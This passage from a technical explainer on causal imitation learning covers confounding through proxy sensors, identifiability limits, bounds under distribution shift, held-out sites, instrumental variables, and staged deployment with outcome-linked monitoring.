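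This method would not reject the compass either. The robot's orientation turns the needle and also determines the expert's action, so the compass passes both parts of the test. Pfrommer and colleagues limit their claims to irrelevant signals that the imitator can observe and do not try to solve hidden confounding. Their method is also deliberately cautious and keeps any feature that might have influenced the expert.

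### Matching results to causes

No single test distinguishes all the explanations, and a robot can have several problems at once. The table lists patterns that each point mainly to one cause. "Responds to the sensor" means the policy's action changes when someone alters the reading by hand.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert and both versions of the imitator decline by similar amounts after the shift | The task became harder, or the expert's own rule suits the old conditions | Switch off the sensor disturbance; the decline should remain |
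| Both versions fail even in the training conditions, especially on long routes, while the expert succeeds | Accumulated error | Return the robot to the expert's path; it should recover for a while |
| Both versions fail only when the hidden variable takes values absent from the demonstrations | Unfamiliar states | Add demonstrations under those values |
| The version with the sensor responds to it and already fails in the training conditions, while the version without it succeeds | Often a signal that the policy's own actions change | Check whether the signal follows the policy's actions |
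| The two versions score alike in training, but after the confounder shift the one with the sensor responds to it and falls much further behind the expert | Confounding through a proxy signal | Drive the sensor and the outcome with separate disturbances; the gap should shrink |
| The policy responds to the sensor, but its success rate holds up across the expected range of conditions | Reliance without much harm | Test any wider range that the robot may meet |
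| The version with the sensor fails after the sensor changes, although P(U) is the same | A calibration fault or other change in the sensor | Restore the original sensor under the same conditions |

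## What can be tested when the hidden variable is unknown or cannot be changed?

An evaluator can turn a needle by hand or vary the wind only after someone has realised that it matters. A hospital or delivery company often has only recordings of people at work, with no simulator and no list of what the recordings leave out. Some questions about a policy trained on such recordings cannot be answered however much data there is, and others can be answered only partly, with each answer depending on an assumption.

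### What the recordings cannot settle

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies an expert who knows the *context* of each episode, such as a patient's disability or a user's interests. The context stays fixed during the episode and may affect both the reward and how actions change the state. The recordings omit the context, but the imitator sees it when acting, unlike the robot in the maze, which never senses the wind. The imitator can also practise in the real environment. The difficulty is that some contexts may have been more or less common when the recordings were made than when the imitator acts.

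Their smallest example has two rooms, B and C. The reward is in B in context 1 and in C in context 2. Suppose the expert went to B in 75% of the recordings. The expert could be choosing B in context 1 and C in the other, with context 1 occurring 75% of the time, or choosing B in context 2 and C in the other, with context 2 occurring 75% of the time. Both rules produce the same recordings, but one always finds the reward and the other never does. Knowing how common each context is today doesn't identify the rule, because we don't know how common each was during recording. If each context had occurred half the time, the expert would have gone to B half the time under either rule, so even knowing that the frequencies hadn't changed would not help.

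In general, let ρ_e be the distribution of contexts in the recordings and ρ_o the distribution where the imitator acts. Tennenholtz and colleagues define an *ambiguity set*, which contains every deterministic policy π with

d(s, a; π, ρ_o) = d(s, a; expert, ρ_e) for every state s and action a,

where d is how often each pair of state and action occurs, averaged over contexts. When ρ_e and ρ_o are equal, any policy in this set could be the optimal one, and the recordings give no grounds for excluding it.

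Tennenholtz and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers an arbitrary shift when the context affects the reward but not how actions change the state, and there are at least as many contexts as actions. Two expert policies could then have produced identical recordings, even though each is the best possible policy under one reward function and the worst possible under another. They conclude that the recordings are useless for imitation in this case unless the engineer knows more about ρ_e or the reward. The theorem describes a worst case, so a little of this knowledge may be enough to make the recordings useful. For example, someone training a robot to feed patients can rule out a reward for keeping the spoon away from the mouth.

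One experiment tested the problem on a simulated recommender system with 100 expert episodes, gradually changing the users' interests towards a mirror image of those in the recorded episodes. With no shift, the imitator reached the optimal score. With the full shift, it learned a catastrophic policy but still appeared optimal by its own training criterion. Practising in the real environment did not reveal the failure because the imitator received no reward there.

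In some problems, the context changes how actions affect the state but not the reward for a given state and action. Tennenholtz and colleagues state that every policy in the ambiguity set is then optimal, as long as every context at deployment also occurred in the recordings. Shifting the distribution of wall layouts had little effect on the result in a four-room grid world where the recordings omitted the layout.

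However, the theorem as printed seems to need another condition. A policy that matches the recorded frequencies earns the same average reward as the expert did in the recordings, but a higher average may be possible at deployment. Suppose a courier's recordings come equally from four sites, two of which have an open short cut, so the courier takes the short cut half the time. At deployment, those two sites account for 50% and 25% of trips. A robot that takes the short cut only at the busier of the two matches the recorded frequencies but fails to use the open short cut at the other. The theorem holds if the shift leaves the best achievable average reward unchanged.

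The impossibility no longer holds when the policy can also learn from a reward. Tennenholtz and colleagues train a policy to earn reward while staying close to the recordings, and they continually reweight whole recorded episodes to resemble what the policy now encounters. They prove that this method converges to an optimal policy under any shift, again provided that the recordings include every deployment context. They leave open whether, in theory, the recordings speed up learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner could also use the reward, so the proof mainly guarantees that misleading recordings do no lasting harm. In four simulated care tasks (feeding, dressing, bathing and drinking), learning with the recordings worked better than learning from reward alone, and the reweighting often helped further.

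### Bounds instead of a score

An engineer who cannot calculate a policy's success rate after a shift may still be able to calculate a range for it. This approach, called *partial identification*, finds every value that fits both the data and the stated assumptions. According to Shao and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues applied it to imitation in 2024, proved that exact imitation is impossible under unobserved confounding without additional assumptions, and developed robust algorithms for that situation.

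The range of 0.24 to 0.91 at the junction was a bound of this kind, but calculating it required the probability of wind before and after the shift. A cruder bound works without naming the hidden variable. Suppose that no hidden condition u becomes more than Λ times as common at deployment, so P′(u) ≤ Λ P(u). If f_u is the policy's failure rate under condition u, and F and F′ are its overall failure rates before and after the shift, then

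F′ = Σᵤ P′(u) f_u ≤ Λ Σᵤ P(u) f_u = ΛF.

A policy that fails in 2% of rollouts under the original conditions can therefore fail in at most 6% after a shift with Λ = 3. The bound is most useful for policies like this one, which almost never fail. The compass follower fails 31% of the time in the training wind, so its bound for the same shift is a much weaker 94%. Its true failure rate at deployment is 60%.

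It becomes useless if deployment brings a condition that never occurred before, since no finite Λ covers that case. Small changes also compound over an episode. In the earlier example of 20 gusts, where the chance of a west wind rose from 25% to 30%, Λ would have to be about 38 (1.2²⁰). Someone also has to choose Λ, and recordings made before deployment cannot confirm that choice.

Tennenholtz and colleagues analyse a similar limit for their own problem. If the odds of each context change by at most a factor Γ, the expert's policy is among those whose frequencies differ from the recorded ones by less than Γ − 1. Frequencies lie between 0 and 1, so once Γ reaches 2 this condition rules out almost no policies. Γ reaches 2 if the wind blows 40% of the time instead of 25%, because that doubles its odds.

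### Holding out a whole site

A more practical check uses recordings from several places, people or days. The engineer trains on all but one of these groups and measures action error on the group left out, without needing to know which hidden variable differs between them.

Suppose three sites each have a junction like the one in the running example. The wind blows a quarter of the time at sites A and B and three-quarters of the time at site C, but nobody has noticed. The engineer holds out each site in turn and clones the expert using equal numbers of demonstrations from the other two.

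| Site held out | What the clone learns from the other two | Accuracy at the held-out site |
|---|---|---|
| A | the compass is wrong half the time, so always take the sheltered route | 67% |
| B | the same | 67% |
| C | follow the compass | 25% |

The result at site C shows that the clone relies on the compass. The engineer needs to look at each site separately, because the 53% average could just mean that the expert is hard to predict.

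If the wind blows a quarter of the time at all three sites, every clone follows the compass and scores 75% at the site left out. The clone that ignores the compass scores 67%, so the three tests appear to give the engineer independent evidence for keeping the compass. But the three sites have the same P(U), so holding one out is another in-distribution test. The chosen policy would still be just as inaccurate at a new site as windy as site C in the table.

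Smaller differences between sites may still reveal a problem. At three sites with wind 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, the compass follower scores 90%, 80% and 70%, beating the sheltered policy, which scores 67% at each. But the compass follower's accuracy varies from site to site, which suggests that it depends on something that differs between them.

A poor score at a new site can have causes other than a misleading sensor. If the expert at one site usually faces the exposed route, the sheltered policy's accuracy there falls from 67% to 33%, although the wind doesn't cause the drop. Comparing clones with and without a suspect input helps separate the two explanations.

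The number of sites matters more than the number of demonstrations. If one deployment site in five has unusual wind, there is a 33% chance that five randomly chosen recording sites include no such site, and an 11% chance that ten include none. Recording another thousand runs at the same five sites does not reduce the 33% chance. The choice of which group to hold out matters too, because holding out operators varies habits and private knowledge, while holding out days varies the weather.

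*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) uses differences between sites during training. Its method, ICIL, splits each observation into a part that behaves the same way at every site and a part specific to each site, and lets the policy use only the shared part. ICIL trains a classifier to identify the site from the shared part, and adjusts that part to make the classifier fail. Other terms in the training objective keep the two parts independent, preserve enough information to predict the next observation, and discourage actions that lead away from familiar states.

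"Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies" tests ICIL on intensive-care records, where the task is to predict when doctors put a patient on a ventilator. The records included an added artificial signal that matched the doctors' action with probability 0.1 at one training site, 0.2 at another and 0.8 at the test site. At the test site, ICIL agreed with the doctors in 85.5% of cases, compared with 78.3% for ordinary behavioral cloning. Holding out one of the training sites would have changed the signal's probability of matching only between 0.1 and 0.2, far less than the change to 0.8 at the test site.

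ICIL needs at least two training environments in which the irrelevant signals differ, and Bica and colleagues assume no hidden confounders. The junction violates that assumption, and the site classifier can also fail there. If the expert faces each route equally often, the compass reads 0 half the time whether or not the wind blows. Nobody could then identify a site from its compass readings, so the classifier gives no reason to discard them.

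### Using the past as an instrument

Some hidden variables create patterns over time that an engineer can use. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) describe a pilot flying a quadcopter in persistent wind. The wind pushes the craft left and is still turning it left a moment later. Being on the left is therefore correlated with turning left in the recordings, so a clone may learn to turn further left when it is already on the left.

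Their remedy is an *instrumental variable*, which influences the input of interest, has no connection to the hidden confounder, and affects the result only through that input. Shao's example is fuel prices, which change the price of airline tickets, vary independently of the demand for travel, and affect sales only through the ticket price. Researchers can therefore use them to separate the effect of ticket price from that of the holiday season. For the quadcopter, the instrument is an earlier position, which influences the current position but could not have been affected by a gust that began later.

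A small linear version shows how this works. Let s be the craft's distance from its intended line. At each step the pilot corrects half of it, and each random gust u affects two consecutive actions:

aₜ = −½ sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁, and sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ.

If the gusts are independent with variance 1, then sₜ has variance 4 and its covariance with aₜ is −1. Behaviour cloning fits the ratio, −1/4, and so corrects only half as strongly as the pilot. In the same wind, its mean squared distance from the line is twice the pilot's. The instrumental estimate uses the earlier position sₜ₋₁ instead:

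Cov(aₜ, sₜ₋₁) / Cov(sₜ, sₜ₋₁) = −1.5 / 3 = −1/2,

which is the pilot's rule.

Comparing the cloned policy with the instrumental one is a test for confounding. Swamy and colleagues prove that the cloned policy minus the instrumental one equals the average hidden noise at each state, here sₜ/4. A large difference in a large dataset suggests a persistent hidden disturbance, which matters most in the states where the difference is greatest. One of their two algorithms needs only the recordings, so an engineer can run this test without a simulator. On simulated lunar-landing and walking tasks, both algorithms came closer than cloning to the expert's intended actions.

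The recovered rule also remains useful if the wind changes. Swamy and colleagues note that it would match the expert's performance in the new wind, provided that the recordings cover the states the policy then reaches. The expert itself may not perform well in that wind, so matching it does not guarantee good performance.

The method fails if the noise lasts longer than the engineer assumed. If each gust in the example affects three actions instead of two, the position one step earlier is no longer independent of the noise, and the estimate becomes −0.34. The position two steps earlier would be valid, but older positions are less predictive of the current one. Shao and colleagues, whose method also uses the history to infer what the expert knew, varied the duration of the noise from 1 to 20 steps and found that performance fell as the duration grew. At 20 steps in their ticket-pricing simulation,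 their method did little better than one that did not infer the expert's private knowledge.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generally verify the duration of the noise from data, although independence tests can sometimes reveal an invalid instrument. Both methods also assume that the noise adds to the expert's action. Without that assumption, the data provide only upper and lower bounds on the expert's rule, yet Shao and colleagues consider the assumption unsuitable for much of healthcare. It also excludes the junction, where the wind never affects the expert's action. Agreement between the cloned and instrumental policies would therefore not rule out a problem with a sensor like the compass.

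Long recordings can help in a different case, when the hidden variable stays fixed throughout each one. Vuorio and colleagues prove that the interventional policy can then be recovered from recordings alone if every recording visits every state and action infinitely often. Each recording shows its own dynamics and how the expert responds to them, so the imitator can look for recordings whose dynamics resemble those it is experiencing. Real recordings can only approximate this condition, and they will miss some states if the expert avoids dangerous situations.

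### Staged deployment and monitoring

Deployment brings conditions that the recordings lack, so an engineer can introduce the policy in stages and check each stage before starting the next. In *shadow mode*, a person does the work while the policy makes predictions that are not acted on. If the wind picks up, the compass follower's agreement with the expert falls before the policy has any control of the robot. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* describes another shift, the recalibration of a hospital device, which could also reduce agreement even if the doctors' rule stayed the same. Shadow mode cannot reveal failures that the policy causes through its own actions, so the next stage gives the policy control at a few supervised sites.

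Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when the distribution of incoming observations differs from that of the training data. The version of the junction where the robot faces each route with equal frequency shows why this is not enough. The table gives the compass follower's results as the wind increases.

| Quantity in the log | Wind 1/4 of the time | Wind 3/4 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Compass reads 0 | 50% | 50% |
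| Robot takes the exposed route | 50% | 50% |
| Success when the compass reads 0 | 75% | 25% |
| Success when the compass reads 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Overall success | 75% | 50% |

The frequencies of the observations and actions do not change. The goal side is as evenly split as before and independent of the reading. An alarm based on any of these would not go off, even though the robot's failure rate doubled.

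To notice the change, the engineer needs a log that connects readings to outcomes:

- the raw sensor readings and the action, for every decision;
- the outcome, including any intervention by a supervisor;
- the site, time, operator and versions of the hardware and software;
- on a sample of runs, an independent measurement of what each sensor is supposed to indicate, such as the robot's heading from an overhead camera.

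With the camera, the engineer could see directly that the compass was now wrong more often than right. Without a camera, the engineer can track success separately for each compass reading. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the fall in success from 75% to 25% at a reading of 0 takes about 12 runs with that reading in each period, or about 24 runs per period overall. Detecting the fall in overall success takes about 55 runs per period. With dozens of sensors, the engineer has to allow for false alarms from so many comparisons, and a relation that involves two sensors together may not appear in the results for either one alone.

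Lower success at one sensor reading could also mean that the task is harder there. Randomly assigning some trips to a version without the suspect sensor lets testers compare the two versions under the same weather.

Supervision can distort these figures. A supervisor who stops the robot whenever it is about to fail prevents the failures that the monitor is meant to detect, so a success rate calculated only from completed runs may rise as the policy gets worse. The engineer should count interventions separately and record the reason for each. Outcomes may also arrive late, as they often do in medicine, and until then the engineer can use only the independent measurements and the expert's disagreement.

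The length of each stage should depend on both how many runs the robot has completed and how much conditions have varied. If the wind is seasonal, ten thousand successful trips in June provide little evidence about January, even if they cover every site.
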